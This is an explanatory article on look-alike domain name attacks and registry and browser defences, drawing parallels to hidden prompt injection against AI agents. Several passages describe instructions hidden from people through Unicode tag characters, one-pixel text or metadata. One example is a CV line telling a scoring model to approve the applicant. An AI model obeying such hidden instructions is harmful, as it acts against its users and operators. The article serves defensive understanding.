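# Lessons from look-alike domain names for hidden instructions aimed at AI agents

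## Text that people and machines read differently

In a homograph attack, a fraudster registers a domain name that looks like a well-known one but contains different characters. A customer who follows a link to it sees a seemingly familiar address and may type a password into the fraudster's site. Browser makers, the registries that run top-level domains such as .com, and the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for text on computers, have worked on defences against these attacks.

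AI agents have brought a related problem. An agent is an AI model that uses tools on a person's behalf, for example to browse the web, send mail or run code. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and a web page, e-mail or document can contain instructions that the model reads but a person looking at it does not see. Both problems arise from the way computers store text.

### Code points, glyphs and scripts

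Computers store text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by digits in base sixteen. The letter a, for example, is U+0061. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design, lists 1,114,112 available code points.

A font is a collection of glyphs, the shapes that appear on the screen, with rules for matching them to code points. The same code point can have different glyphs. An Arabic letter changes shape depending on its position in the word, and the Chinese character for "bone" looks noticeably different across typefaces, with some forms preferred in China and others in Japan. Several code points can also share one shape. In most fonts, a reader has little or no chance of telling the Latin o from the Cyrillic o or the Greek omicron.

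The Unicode Consortium knew that some characters would look alike and accepted it. It generally avoids duplicates within a script, meaning a writing system such as Latin, Cyrillic or Greek, but not across scripts. French, German and English therefore share one code point for Y, while Latin, Cyrillic and Greek each have their own for o. The Consortium explains that many older character sets already kept those letters apart, and text has to remain intact when converted to and from them. Merging look-alikes would also make it harder to convert capitals to lowercase. Three different characters look like a capital D with a bar through it, but each has its own lowercase form, so a program couldn't determine which one to produce from a single merged capital. The look-alikes are permanent because the Consortium guarantees that a character keeps its code point once assigned.

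### Characters that leave no mark

Some code points are normally invisible because plain text has to hold whatever a program needs to display it legibly, and some of that information, such as where a line may break or which way a phrase runs, has no shape of its own. The table lists the main kinds of invisible character, with an ordinary use of each, from the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* and its emoji standard.

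| Kind | Code points | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks where a line may break in Thai or Khmer, which put no visible spaces between words |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | U+200D and U+200C | Connect or separate neighbouring letters in Persian and in Indic scripts; the joiner also fuses several emojis into one |
| Direction controls | U+200E, U+200F and ten others | Keep the order right where Arabic or Hebrew meets English |
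| Variation selectors | U+FE0F and others | Choose between versions of a character, such as the colour emoji and the plain symbol |
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Name the region in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales |

Software can ignore these characters for some purposes. The Unicode Consortium expects spell-checkers and search functions to ignore the joiners, for example. In Indic scripts, however, a joiner can make a difference that matters to the reader, and the Consortium warns against blindly filtering out every joiner.

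Tag characters are invisible duplicates of the ASCII characters (basic letters, digits and punctuation), designed to label the language of a passage. This use proved complicated and unnecessary, and the Unicode Consortium deprecated the tags in version 5.1 of the standard. It brought all but one of them back in versions 8.0 and 9.0 for use in emojis. The Scottish flag emoji, for example, is a black flag followed by tag characters for the region's code. Software that doesn't support tags shows only the black flag.

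Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (October 2024) demonstrates hidden text with a file that appears in a browser as an empty pair of square brackets. A script that prints the name of each code point reveals twelve more between the brackets, which spell the blog's name. Several commenters instead saw a row of stray accented letters, which one of them attributed to software guessing the wrong encoding for the file. Whether a code point is invisible therefore depends on the program displaying it.

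### From typing a domain name to looking it up

A domain name consists of labels separated by dots, so www.example.com has three. The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into network addresses, originally used names made of the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. An internationalized domain name (IDN) also contains other characters. The Internet Society (2003) published the first standard for such names, which was meant to introduce them without changing the existing directory, so the user's own software had to convert them. The standard covered only domain names, "not free text".

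The name öbb.at shows the steps.

1. The user types the name. The ö may arrive as one code point, or as an o followed by a separate code point for the two dots. The browser therefore begins with normalization, which converts text to a standard form before anything compares or uses it.
2. The browser takes the labels one at a time. The label "at" is plain ASCII and stays as it is. The label "öbb" is not, so the browser applies Punycode, an algorithm that rewrites a Unicode label in ASCII. The output keeps the basic letters, bb, and adds a short code, eka, which records the missing character and its place.
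3. The prefix xn-- goes in front, to tell other software that the label needs decoding. The whole name is now xn--bb-eka.at.
4. The browser sends that form to the DNS servers, which handle it like any other name and return an address.
5. In the address bar, the browser shows either öbb.at or xn--bb-eka.at. The choice has no effect on where the connection goes.

Klensin (2010), in *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)*, defined the terms for a revised standard, which kept both Punycode and the prefix. The Unicode Consortium notes in its compatibility guidance that the old and new rules give the same result for öbb.at. The rules differ on four characters, including the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. According to the Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*, some of the four are common in German, Greek, Farsi and Sinhala, so an invisible character can be part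 of ordinary spelling even in a domain name.

Several parties have control over such a name. The registry runs the top-level domain and decides which names may exist directly under it. It can, for instance, refuse every character outside a fixed list. The registrar takes a customer's order and can either pass it to the registry or refuse it. Google notes in its description of how Chrome handles IDNs that some registrars refuse confusable names, mostly by restricting the characters they allow, but many do not.

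The browser's maker decides what appears in the address bar, and registries and registrars have no say in it. Chrome can display a suspicious label in Punycode or show a full-page warning before the site, but it cannot cancel the registration, and the name still works in other software. The registry for a top-level domain also doesn't control every label in a name. Klensin uses "registry" for whoever administers a zone at any level of the DNS, which includes the owner of example.com, who can add new labels in front of it without asking the registry for .com.

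### From a web page to a model with tools

A browser turns a web page's source code into the page a person sees. Besides the text people see, the source contains layout instructions, programmers' comments to one another, and metadata for search engines and other software. The layout instructions can also hide text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes pages that shrink text to a single pixel or make it almost transparent.

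An agent often reaches the same page by another route. A program downloads the source and extracts the text, throwing away most of the markup. If the layout instructions go too, a sentence one pixel high comes out looking like every other sentence. (An agent that works from screenshots gets something closer to what a person would see.)

A tokenizer then converts the text into numbers that the model can work with. It cuts the text into tokens, which are short runs of characters, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. This process doesn't use fonts, and many tokenizers fall back on smaller units for rare characters, down to single bytes, so a code point with no glyph can still reach the model.

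The surrounding application places those tokens in one long sequence with the operator's instructions and the user's request, and the model predicts what should come next. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with a database in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Database engineers can keep a query and a visitor's input apart, so that the engine never runs the input as a command. A language model, he writes, has no such separation: "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour its instructions over its data, or mark which part is data, but in his view these measures try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

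Tools turn the model's output into actions. The model writes a request, say to fetch a page or send a message, and software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. A page that the agent fetched a minute ago can therefore affect the e-mail it sends now. David C's rule of thumb for estimating the damage from an attack is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the same tools.

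Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The name dates from 2022, and at first people mostly thought of a user typing such text into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives in content the model reads, so its author needs no access to the system. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) distinguishes the trusted prompt, which the system's designer writes, from untrusted outside material, which includes retrieved documents, the results of tool calls and the code of websites. The attacker puts an instruction into the outside material.

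Greshake and colleagues tested hidden instructions on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see them. They also listed several ways such text can reach a model. A search can retrieve it from a public page, it can arrive by e-mail, or a user can paste it into a chatbot as part of a passage copied from a website. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, gives Unicode tags as an example of added text that a model processes but a reader never sees.

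An indirect injection can be visible or hidden. If a job applicant writes a visible sentence in a CV telling the employer's model to recommend them, and the model follows it, the attack has worked. The instruction is hidden if a person looking at the same CV cannot see it.

Such attacks have moved beyond demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that hid their instructions off-screen or in metadata. One was a payment scam posing as software documentation. Google scanned the web and found a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security, though the researchers saw no sign of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

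### Who is mistaken

A look-alike domain deceives people who go by the shape of the letters, but software still processes the name correctly. Google's example is ebay.com with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin a. The browser encodes the exact code points in the link, and the DNS returns the address for that exact name, which is unrelated to eBay's. Google also points out that a password manager will not fill in a password on a domain that differs from the one it has stored.

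A hidden instruction targets the machine. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has added a line of invisible text telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV and has not misread it, because the extra line never appears on the screen. The model receives that line as tokens like any others and may act on it.

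## The first fake domains and the shutdown of 2005

### A microsoft.com with Russian letters

On 7 April 2000, an anonymous website copied the look of the Bloomberg news service and reported that a buyer was about to acquire PairGain Technologies for roughly twice its market value. A link to the story appeared on a Yahoo message board about the company, and the share price jumped 31 per cent before it collapsed. The link used a numerical address instead of a domain name, but many readers still believed the story.

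Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, two students at the Technion in Israel, began *The Homograph Attack* with this hoax and asked what a convincing address would have added to it. Their paper came out in December 2001, and a shorter version followed in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2002, while standards bodies were still choosing a technique for internationalized domain names. The designers had already excluded many confusing characters, such as the many variants of the hyphen, but they could not exclude ordinary Russian letters, because Russian names need them.

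To prove the point, the two students registered a microsoft.com with Cyrillic letters in place of the c and the o's. According to Gabrilovich's web page, also called *The Homograph Attack*, they did this legally through Register.com. Few people could have fallen for the name at the time, because most browsers needed an add-on to handle it and some displayed a long garbled string beginning with bq--, from an encoding older than Punycode. Simpler imitations already existed. Someone had registered every version of microsoft.com with a zero for one or both o's, as well as bl00mberg.com.

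The paper's worst case was a site at a fake bank address that relayed everything to the real bank. Customers would see their own accounts and notice nothing while the attacker collected their passwords. Since people usually click links rather than type addresses, the attacker would only have to plant the fake address on a few popular sites, and anyone who bookmarked it might keep using it for years.

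The simplest remedy the authors considered was to ban names that mix alphabets, but they thought this would also block useful names such as CNNenEspañol.com. A browser could instead colour every foreign letter in an address, which they expected many users to find intrusive, or colour only names that mix alphabets within a single word. For more security, it could use a map of identical-looking letters to check whether the requested name resembled another registered name, and warn the user if it did. They mentioned no drawback to this last check.

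Their Spanish example is not quite right. Unicode counts ñ as a Latin letter, so a ban on mixing scripts would have allowed CNNenEspañol.com. The ban would also allow a fake that only adds an accent to a Latin letter.

### ShmooCon and the switch to Punycode

The 2003 standard included part of this advice. In *IDN and Homographs Spoofing*, Seng (2005) recalled that the standard suggested that programs visibly mark names containing several scripts, and complained that many did not. He also blamed VeriSign, the .com registry, which he said let customers register any IDN they liked.

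By then Firefox, Safari and Opera all supported IDNs without an add-on. Eric Johanson of the Shmoo Group, a hacker collective, registered a paypal.com with a Cyrillic letter for the first a and reported the problem to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. He filed the report, *Protect against homograph attacks (spoofing using punycode IDNs)*, under the username ericj, and it drew well over a hundred comments. He learned of the earlier paper only after filing the report. Another participant in the discussion found that someone else had registered three names imitating Amazon, Microsoft and PayPal on 8 January.

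Johanson notified the vendors on 19 January 2005 and went public on 6 February at ShmooCon, a hacker convention in Washington. Kovacs (2005), in *The state of homograph attacks*, forwarded Johanson's advisory to a security mailing list. The browser's padlock gave no protection because the group had obtained a valid SSL certificate for the fake name. Such a certificate confirms that a site controls the name it uses, and the Shmoo Group did control this one. A user who opened the certificate could have seen the name in Punycode. InternetNews' *Firefox, Others at Phishing Risk* (2005) quoted the group as having "no idea how to fix this". Roberts (2005) noted in *Experts* that the trick depended on how browsers displayed IDNs. Internet Explorer was unaffected because it did not support IDNs without a plug-in.

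By the time of the advisory, Opera had replied but VeriSign and Apple had not. Yngve Pettersen, one of Opera's senior developers, wrote on 20 January that the problem was inherent in IDNs and Unicode. Johanson had suggested a warning whenever a name used Punycode, but Pettersen answered that this would be "maddening" for Chinese and Japanese users and would irritate many Europeans. He wanted the companies that sell and administer names to limit the combinations they accept, as Norway's already did. He also noted that the fake names would not work against Opera's password manager or cookies. According to the advisory, Opera believed its implementation was correct and would make no changes.

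Mozilla's contributors spent the next week looking for a filter. One of them considered a table of look-alikes, much like the map in the 2001 paper. Even without Chinese and Korean characters, Unicode then had 12,886 letters and symbols, so someone would have had to inspect 83,018,055 pairs. A rule against mixing scripts seemed to require far less work. The same contributor checked a list of 47,158 English words and found that 99.7 per cent contained at least one letter with a look-alike in another script, while only 35 words consisted entirely of letters with look-alikes in Russian. The rule would therefore block nearly all of an attacker's choices, but not names written wholly in Cyrillic, as was demonstrated in 2017 with a fake apple.com.

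The harder question was who should fix the problem. Gerv, the developer Mozilla had assigned to the bug, did not think the browser maker should do it. He argued that if Mozilla built its own tables of look-alike characters, people would blame it for every character the tables missed, and the registries could keep selling whatever names they liked. He preferred to make IDNs look ugly in badly run top-level domains, so that customers would stop buying them there. Others replied that registrars competed too fiercely for this to work, and that the money was in .com.

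By 15 February, Mozilla planned to switch IDN support off by default, according to *Mozilla response to IDN homograph exploit* (Ippolito, 2005). Netcraft's *Firefox to Disable IDN Support as Phishing Defense* quotes Mozilla calling this "obviously an unsatisfactory solution in the long term". Mozilla's *Internationalized Domain Name (IDN) homograph spoofing* (2005), dated 24 February, announced that Firefox 1.0.1 would instead display all IDNs in Punycode as a "temporary measure", until registries, standards bodies and browser makers could agree on a plan. This milder change kept the sites working but made their addresses unreadable. Mozilla later restored the Unicode form for a list of approved top-level domains, 21 of them when CircleID, a site about internet policy, reported the change.

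Apple and KDE, the maker of the Konqueror browser, also released updates, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple web browsers vulnerable to spoofing via Internationalized Domain Name support* (2005), first published on 22 March. It lists none from Opera, which added some defences later.

The switch to displaying Punycode helped PayPal, whose real domain name is plain ASCII, because a customer who saw an address beginning xn--pypal had good reason to stop. It did much less for organisations whose real names are IDNs, since the genuine address and a fake would both appear as xn-- followed by odd letters. A Mozilla contributor had objected to showing Punycode for this reason, and added that it would make the browser look broken in regions where IDNs were common.

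The switch also worked only if a person looked at the address before typing a password. Someone who sends an AI agent to read a page may never see the page themselves. Even a clear display would come too late if the agent had already acted on a hidden instruction.

### Nine days at the University of Washington

All this happened before anyone had measured how often people came across such names. Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006) tried to measure this in *Cutting through the Confusion*, using their own computer science department of about 800 staff and students. For nine days they recorded the web requests leaving the department's network and extracted the server name from each. They counted 828 clients (network addresses, roughly one per computer), 3,425 server names and 452,654 requests.

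They then generated look-alikes for every name on the list, replacing up to three characters with ones that a draft Unicode report listed as confusable, and looked up each result in the DNS to see whether it existed. They found 399 registered look-alikes, imitating 298 of the names the department had visited. No client had visited any of the look-alikes.

Most of the 399 differed from the original by one character, and fewer than 3 per cent differed by three. To see how many names they had missed by stopping at three, the researchers tried all 52,008 possible look-alikes of microsoft.com and paypal.com. They found one more, a version of microsoft.com with five substitutions. Popular sites attracted more imitations. This pattern was stronger for imitations with foreign letters, 80 per cent of which copied the most popular 30 per cent of sites.

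Only 12 per cent of the look-alikes used non-Latin characters, which had caused the alarm in 2005. The share was 15 per cent when the researchers repeated the search for the 500 most popular websites. The rest used plain Latin characters, such as a capital I in place of a small l.

Holgers and colleagues also opened every site they had found and sorted them by purpose. Most showed advertisements. A few redirected visitors to a competitor, and very few copied the real site. The copies were parodies or warnings about homograph attacks, and none tried to collect sensitive information.

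The finding of zero visits is weaker evidence than it seems. By a common rule of thumb, if something fails to happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). For 828 clients over nine days, that limit is 0.36 per cent, so in a population of a million computers, about 3,600 could have visited a fake site in that time without contradicting the result. The department was also not a random sample, and computer scientists may be more careful than most people. The trace covered only unencrypted requests, so it would have missed visits to a fake site that used a certificate, as Johanson's could.

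The survey of registered names is more reliable, since it didn't depend on who happened to be browsing. But it too was a snapshot, and could easily have missed a phishing site that lasted only a few days. Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser, still couldn't open IDNs by itself, so attackers had little reason to buy them. The paper predicted that this would change with version 7. It concluded that homograph attacks were rare and not severe for the time being, which is about as much as the data can support.

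### Later counts

In 2018, Liu, Lu and colleagues published a much larger count in *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*. They used the registries' own lists from autumn 2017, rather than observing users, and covered .com, .net, .org and 53 top-level domains in non-Latin scripts. Among 154 million names they found 1,472,836 IDNs, of which 6,241 (0.42 per cent) were on the blacklists of three security companies. More than half of the blacklisted names were Chinese, and many of those advertised online gambling, which is illegal in China, without imitating anybody.

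To find imitations, the researchers drew each IDN as an image and compared it with images of the 1,000 most popular domains, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.95 they found 1,516 look-alikes, 91 of which looked exactly like the original. The registration records they could get showed that the brands owned 73. The blacklists included only 100.

Most of these names were idle. In a sample of 100, 34 led to no address, 10 returned errors, 16 were for sale, 14 were parked (showing only placeholder pages or advertisements) and 11 hosted test pages. Liu and colleagues found one real attack, an imitation of the Chinese payment service Alipay. There may well have been earlier attacks, since many of the look-alikes were on blacklists.

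By changing one character at a time, the researchers generated 42,671 convincing look-alikes of the same popular sites. Only 237 were registered, so attackers could still register many more. The researchers tried to buy ten look-alikes from the registrar GoDaddy, which approved every order. A list of the world's most popular sites can miss local targets. *ShamFinder* (2019), a study of automated detection, cites work by Chiba and colleagues that found many look-alike attacks on non-English brands.

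The newest figures come from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. It compares the shares of IDNs and plain ASCII names that appear on block lists of suspected abuse. For late 2022 to 2024, CADE's *ICANN publishes Internationalized Domain Names Reputation Block List Analysis* gives quarterly averages of 2,862 reported IDNs, or 0.19 per cent of those registered, and 1.75 million reported ASCII names, or 0.81 per cent. ICANN's next analysis (2026), covering October 2023 to September 2025, put the shares at 0.09 per cent for IDNs and 0.47 per cent for ASCII names.

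Reported phishing seems to have risen among both IDNs and ASCII names, if the two analyses counted it in the same way. The overall shares appear to fall because the earlier analysis included spam, which made up about two-thirds of the reports, and the later one did not. Counting only phishing, the earlier shares were roughly 0.06 per cent for IDNs and 0.22 per cent for ASCII names.

In both periods an IDN was several times less likely than an ASCII name to be on a block list. Even among IDNs in Latin script, the most heavily reported group, only 0.26 per cent were listed in the later period. These figures don't show how many of the reported IDNs imitated another name, or how many people they deceived. Browsers may have made the trick unprofitable, or fraudsters may never have needed it because plain ASCII names work well enough. The low numbers are consistent with either explanation.

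Some attackers use look-alike domain names. CircleID's *IDNs, Native Language Characters and Homograph Attacks* (2024), an article by a company that sells domain data, describes a malware campaign called Nitrogen that offered a fake installer for the file-transfer program WinSCP. The campaign used a domain name with an accent on the i. Every letter was Latin, so a rule against mixing scripts would not have caught it.

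## Mozilla's approved list and ICANN's rules for registries

### How a registry got onto the list

From February 2005, Firefox displayed every IDN in Punycode. Mozilla wanted to bring back readable addresses without judging each name, so it decided to evaluate the registries. By late July, Firefox showed IDNs in Unicode under 21 approved top-level domains and in Punycode under all others. According to the announcement quoted in CircleID's *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox in Response to IDN Homographs Spoofing*, Firefox had no menu for editing the list because the list was a security feature. Opera had tried something similar a little earlier. A discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker mentions a test version of Opera 8 with 13 approved domains.

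Mozilla's *IDN-enabled TLDs* sets out the conditions for joining the list. A registry had to publish the characters it accepted and keep to that policy. If any of those characters looked alike, the policy also had to say how the registry would stop different owners from getting look-alike names. Only the registry could apply, and applications went to Gerv, the developer who had argued in February that Mozilla should not build its own tables of look-alikes. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, Mozilla several times made a registry change its policy, or put it into practice, before adding the registry to the list.

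Mozilla said it would judge look-alikes by the Unicode Consortium's list of confusables and by common sense. It had not decided whether letters that differ only in an accent counted. At normal sizes, that difference can be the shade of one pixel. For the time being, Mozilla strongly advised registries to treat such letters as look-alikes.

By April 2008 the list had grown to 31 top-level domains, among them .org, .info, .de, .cn and .jp. It did not include .com, the largest, so every IDN under .com still appeared in Punycode.

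Mozilla also kept a short list of characters that Firefox would never display in a domain name. The first were two symbols that resemble a slash. Because a slash marks the end of the domain name in a web address, a fake one can make part of a long name look like the path to a page. Mozilla banned both symbols immediately because anyone who owns a domain can use such characters in its subdomains. The list later covered invisible characters too, and it remained in use after Mozilla stopped approving registries.

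Neil Harris defended the scheme on a mailing list for network operators, in a message that Mozilla reprinted. He wrote that it took about ten lines of code and did not require changing the DNS or adding large character tables to the browser. He thought a rule about scripts would not have been enough, because the Latin alphabet has plenty of subtle look-alikes. He also expected the list to push registries to publish their policies, since their customers would want readable addresses.

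On the same mailing list, Weimer (2005), in *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox in Response to IDN Homographs Spoofing*, questioned why the one label that a registry controls mattered so much. He objected that browsers of the time did not display that label if the whole name was long enough, and that few users knew to read a domain name from right to left.

### The rules of 2012

The list protected users well, by Mozilla's own account, but it also caused Firefox to display many legitimate names as Punycode. In 2009 a user complained in *Cyrillic IDN URL changes to "xn--" in the location bar* about a Russian address under .su, and Mozilla closed the report as "won't fix". After Russia opened .рф, a top-level domain in Cyrillic, the report *Cyrillic domain names* showed that Firefox turned президент.рф ("president") into two labels of Punycode. No Latin name looks like that address,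 but Firefox converted it because the registry was not on the list yet.

*Universal Acceptability* (Frakes, 2011), a talk for the Mozilla Foundation at an ICANN meeting in Singapore, warned future registries that "My TLD will just work" was an unsafe assumption. ICANN was about to allow many new top-level domains, and Mozilla would have had to examine them all or let its approved list fall badly out of date.

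In 2012 it therefore added a check that Firefox could carry out by itself:

1. If the top-level domain is on the approved list, Firefox displays Unicode and checks nothing else.
2. Otherwise, it looks at each label separately. Every character must be one that the revised IDN standard, IDNA2008, permits.
3. All the letters must come from one script or from an accepted combination. Japanese names may mix their three scripts with Latin, for example. Latin may also appear with one other script, but never with Cyrillic or Greek.
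4. Firefox also rejects some rarer oddities, such as digits from two numbering systems or the same accent mark twice in a row.
5. A label that fails any of these tests appears in Punycode.

Mozilla hoped that people who read a script would notice small differences within it. Under .com, every IDN had previously appeared in Punycode, so a name written wholly in Cyrillic could not pass for a Latin one. Under the new rules it could, because a name passed the check if all its letters came from one script. Mozilla knew this and held that registries had to prevent such registrations.

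Mozilla kept the old list because some names that had worked might otherwise have appeared as Punycode, and because the list could give a registry with a good policy more freedom than the general rules did.

### Approval that reached too far

In 2015 the Firefox user bahutpraxis typed in an imitation of addons.mozilla.org, the site for downloading Firefox extensions. Every a and o in "addons" and "mozilla" was Cyrillic, and the other letters were Latin. The 2012 rules reject this mixture, yet the address bar showed the name in Unicode, and it looked just like the real one. The bug report, *The URL*, asked for the name to be shown in Punycode instead.

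Simon Montagu, a Mozilla developer, answered that Firefox was working as designed. The list included .org, so Firefox relied on that registry to refuse mixed scripts and skipped its own check. Firefox displayed the same imitation in Punycode under .ru, which was not on the list, and under .org once the list was switched off.

Gerv did not think this was a real attack. He first took the imitation for a subdomain of mozilla.org, which only Mozilla could create. Montagu pointed out that "mozilla" also contained Cyrillic letters, which made it a different domain. Gerv had already argued that an attacker would have to register such a domain with the .org registry, whose policy forbade it. Nobody in the discussion said they had registered it.

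But Gerv had not realised that approving a registry switched off the check for every label in a name. The .org registry controls only the label directly before .org. For labels further left, it refers queries to the domain owner's name servers, so its policy on scripts cannot apply there.

This matters most where the owner of a domain gives out labels to strangers. Gerv's example was a cloud provider that gives each customer a name under the provider's domain. If one customer has the label "addons", another could request the same word with Cyrillic look-alikes for some of the letters. Firefox would have displayed the two names alike if they were under an approved top-level domain. An agent restricted to approved sites has a similar problem when one of those sites publishes text written by strangers.

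Gerv suggested checking only the labels that the registry did not control. Montagu was not sure how Firefox could identify those labels. The boundary of the registry's control varies, since people buy names directly under .org but also, in Britain, under .co.uk.

Mozilla's security reviewers had noticed the flaw while examining the new rules. In *Eliminate the IDN TLD whitelist*, one of them, dveditz, had proposed dropping the list a release or two after the script check arrived, because registries "only control the domains they issue". By the time Gerv revived the proposal, dveditz thought the change was two years overdue. Montagu worried about legitimate names and found one, nam-việt.vn, that would have been displayed as Punycode. Unicode 8.0 solved this by classing the Vietnamese accented letters as recommended characters.

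Firefox 43 then switched the list off by default, and from then on the script check applied to every label under every top-level domain. (According to a much later comment on the .org report, the fix came from a change in Firefox 58 "or so".)

### What a registry has to decide

Firefox now depended on registries only for names that it could not evaluate with its own check. Registries' duties to the public come partly from the technical standard and, for some registries, partly from their contracts with ICANN.

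IDNA2008 determines which code points can appear in domain names, and each registry must then choose a smaller set for its own domain. *Internationalized Domain Names in Applications (IDNA)* (Klensin and Freytag, 2024) explains that this is necessary because writing systems differ and change so much that no single list or simple set of rules could protect everyone from confusion. The standard therefore expects registries to accept only characters that they or their advisers thoroughly understand. This duty applies at every level of the DNS, so in principle it also covers the cloud provider in Gerv's example.

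Many registries seem to have missed this, although the 2010 text calls the additional restrictions "mandatory", as ICANN's training slides, *Internationalized Domain Names* (2026), point out. Klensin, who wrote that text, and Freytag concede in a draft clarification, due to expire in April 2025, that the 2010 wording may have underemphasised the point. They also note that the ban on mixing scripts is not part of IDNA2008, although many registries have adopted it.

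A registry's rules can restrict where characters appear as well as which ones are allowed. In Thai, one vowel sign typed twice looks like a different vowel sign. Thai needs both signs, so ICANN's rules allow them but forbid the doubling. Catalan's raised dot may appear only between two l's, as in col·legi.

These controls are possible because a new domain name does not work until the registry has recorded it. No equivalent body has to register the text of web pages and e-mails before an agent reads it.

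Klensin and Freytag doubt that commercial registries will do much of this voluntarily. The early DNS was built on the assumption that whoever ran a domain would act in the interest of its users, but a registry that makes its money selling names may fear that any restriction will reduce its sales. Klensin and Freytag expect such a registry to apply a restriction only if software can enforce it or if there is clear evidence that a particular name would do harm. A ban on mixed scripts is easy to automate, but deciding whether a name in one script resembles a brand in another takes more work and can mean refusing a legitimate word.

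### Names that count as the same

Readers may regard two names as the same even though their code points differ. The Chinese name of Macau, for example, ends in 门 (U+95E8) in simplified characters and in 門 (U+9580) in traditional ones. Registries call such pairs variants. The term also covers unrelated letters that look identical, as in the Latin word "epic" and its four-letter Cyrillic counterpart, an example in ICANN's slides.

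A registry can block a variant, so that nobody can register it, or reserve it for the owner of the original name. ICANN recommends blocking as many variants as possible. Chinese is a common exception, because readers may type a name in either simplified or traditional characters. Some registries automatically activate the traditional version for a customer who registers the simplified one. The .eu registry has bundled look-alike names since May 2015, so registering one makes the rest unavailable.

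No general rule yet requires variants of a name to go to the same owner. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic top-level domains such as .com and .org, proposed one in its *Phase 2 Final Report on the Internationalized Domain Names Expedited Policy Development* (2024). The proposal would require all variants of a name to go to the same customer through the same registrar, or to nobody. The registrar matters because each one keeps its own customer records, and a registry can hardly tell whether customers of two registrars are the same person.

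The proposal would let existing owners keep their names. If two people already hold variants of one name, nobody could get another variant until only one owner remains. The proposal covers only the label directly under the top-level domain, so it would not help the cloud provider's customers. The GNSO Council approved the report in November 2024. In May 2026, the GNSO's status page, *EPDP Internationalized Domain Names*, still listed the ICANN Board's decision as "TBD".

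### From "must" to "encouraged"

ICANN published its first guidelines for registries in June 2003, a few months after the first IDN standard. ICANN's *IDN Implementation Guidelines* dates version 2.0 to November 2005, nine months after the ShmooCon demonstration, and version 3.0 to 2011.

The next revision took much longer. A working group formed in October 2015 and finished version 4.0 in May 2018. The Board then held back five of the guidelines in that version because, according to ICANN, they overlapped with the GNSO's work on variants. The rest became version 4.1 in September 2022. ICANN planned to put it into force in the third quarter of 2024, but it took effect only in April 2025, according to an ICANN announcement from August 2025.

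ICANN (2024) illustrates the purpose of the rules with the name good-tickets.example, in which the first o is a Greek omicron and the second is a Latin o. A registry must refuse this name because the label mixes two scripts. The table shows how strict the rules on this and related problems are in ICANN's *Guidelines for the Implementation of Internationalized Domain Names Version 4.1* (2022).

| Problem | What version 4.1 says |
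|---|---|
| Characters outside the registry's published list | The registry must refuse the name |
| Several scripts in one label | The registry must refuse the name, except in languages that normally mix scripts |
| Look-alikes from different scripts, where mixing is allowed | The registry must not permit both, unless it has a clear policy to limit confusion |
| Look-alikes within one script | ICANN encourages registries to consider a policy |
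| Whole-script confusables | ICANN encourages registries to apply additional constraints |
| Variants with different owners | Deferred |

A registry can therefore comply with version 4.1 and still sell an all-Cyrillic imitation of a Latin name, if its published list includes the Cyrillic letters. One of the deferred guidelines covers whole-script confusables, but it says only that registries "should" publish their policies on them. Mozilla had left it to registries to handle these names, and ICANN lets each registry decide whether to do so.

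ICANN acknowledges in its notes to the guidelines that tables and policies cannot catch every visual similarity. Even in plain ASCII, the letter l resembles the digit 1. The usual remedy for look-alike ASCII names is a dispute procedure based on trademark law, which can help a company recover a name or have it cancelled but does little for people who gave away their passwords before the company found out.

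A registry that wants to do more can use existing data. ICANN's rules for top-level domains treat the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic o as variants of one another, and the guidelines suggest using the same data for names registered under those domains. ICANN also publishes reference rules for 60 languages and scripts, which it uses to review the tables of registries that run generic top-level domains. In May 2026 it invited comments on a revised set, including a "full variant" version for Latin.

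### How much the guidelines cover

In March 2024, ICANN found 754 registrations under generic top-level domains that might break version 4.1, which it gave as 0.0003 per cent of 219 million. But nearly all of the 219 million names are plain ASCII and cannot mix scripts. The GNSO counts only about 1.5 million IDNs under generic top-level domains, so the share of IDNs that might break the rules is roughly 0.05 per cent. This is still very low, and it shows that registries mostly follow the compulsory rules. However, the 754 would not include whole-script confusables, because they break none of those rules.

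The guidelines bind generic registries and their registrars by contract. For country-code registries, which run domains such as .de and .cn, they are mainly good practice, although ICANN's fast-track procedure for country codes in other scripts also includes them. This exception is large because about 71 per cent of the 4.3 million IDNs in a 2026 survey were under country codes, according to ICANN's slides. The largest group, 779,000 names, was under .рф.

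Country-code registries are not necessarily laxer. Many serve a few languages and can limit names to the characters those languages use, and most of the top-level domains on Mozilla's list in 2008 were country codes. But each country-code registry makes its own decisions, so the rules for a name still depend on the registry that sells it.

### Brands with accents

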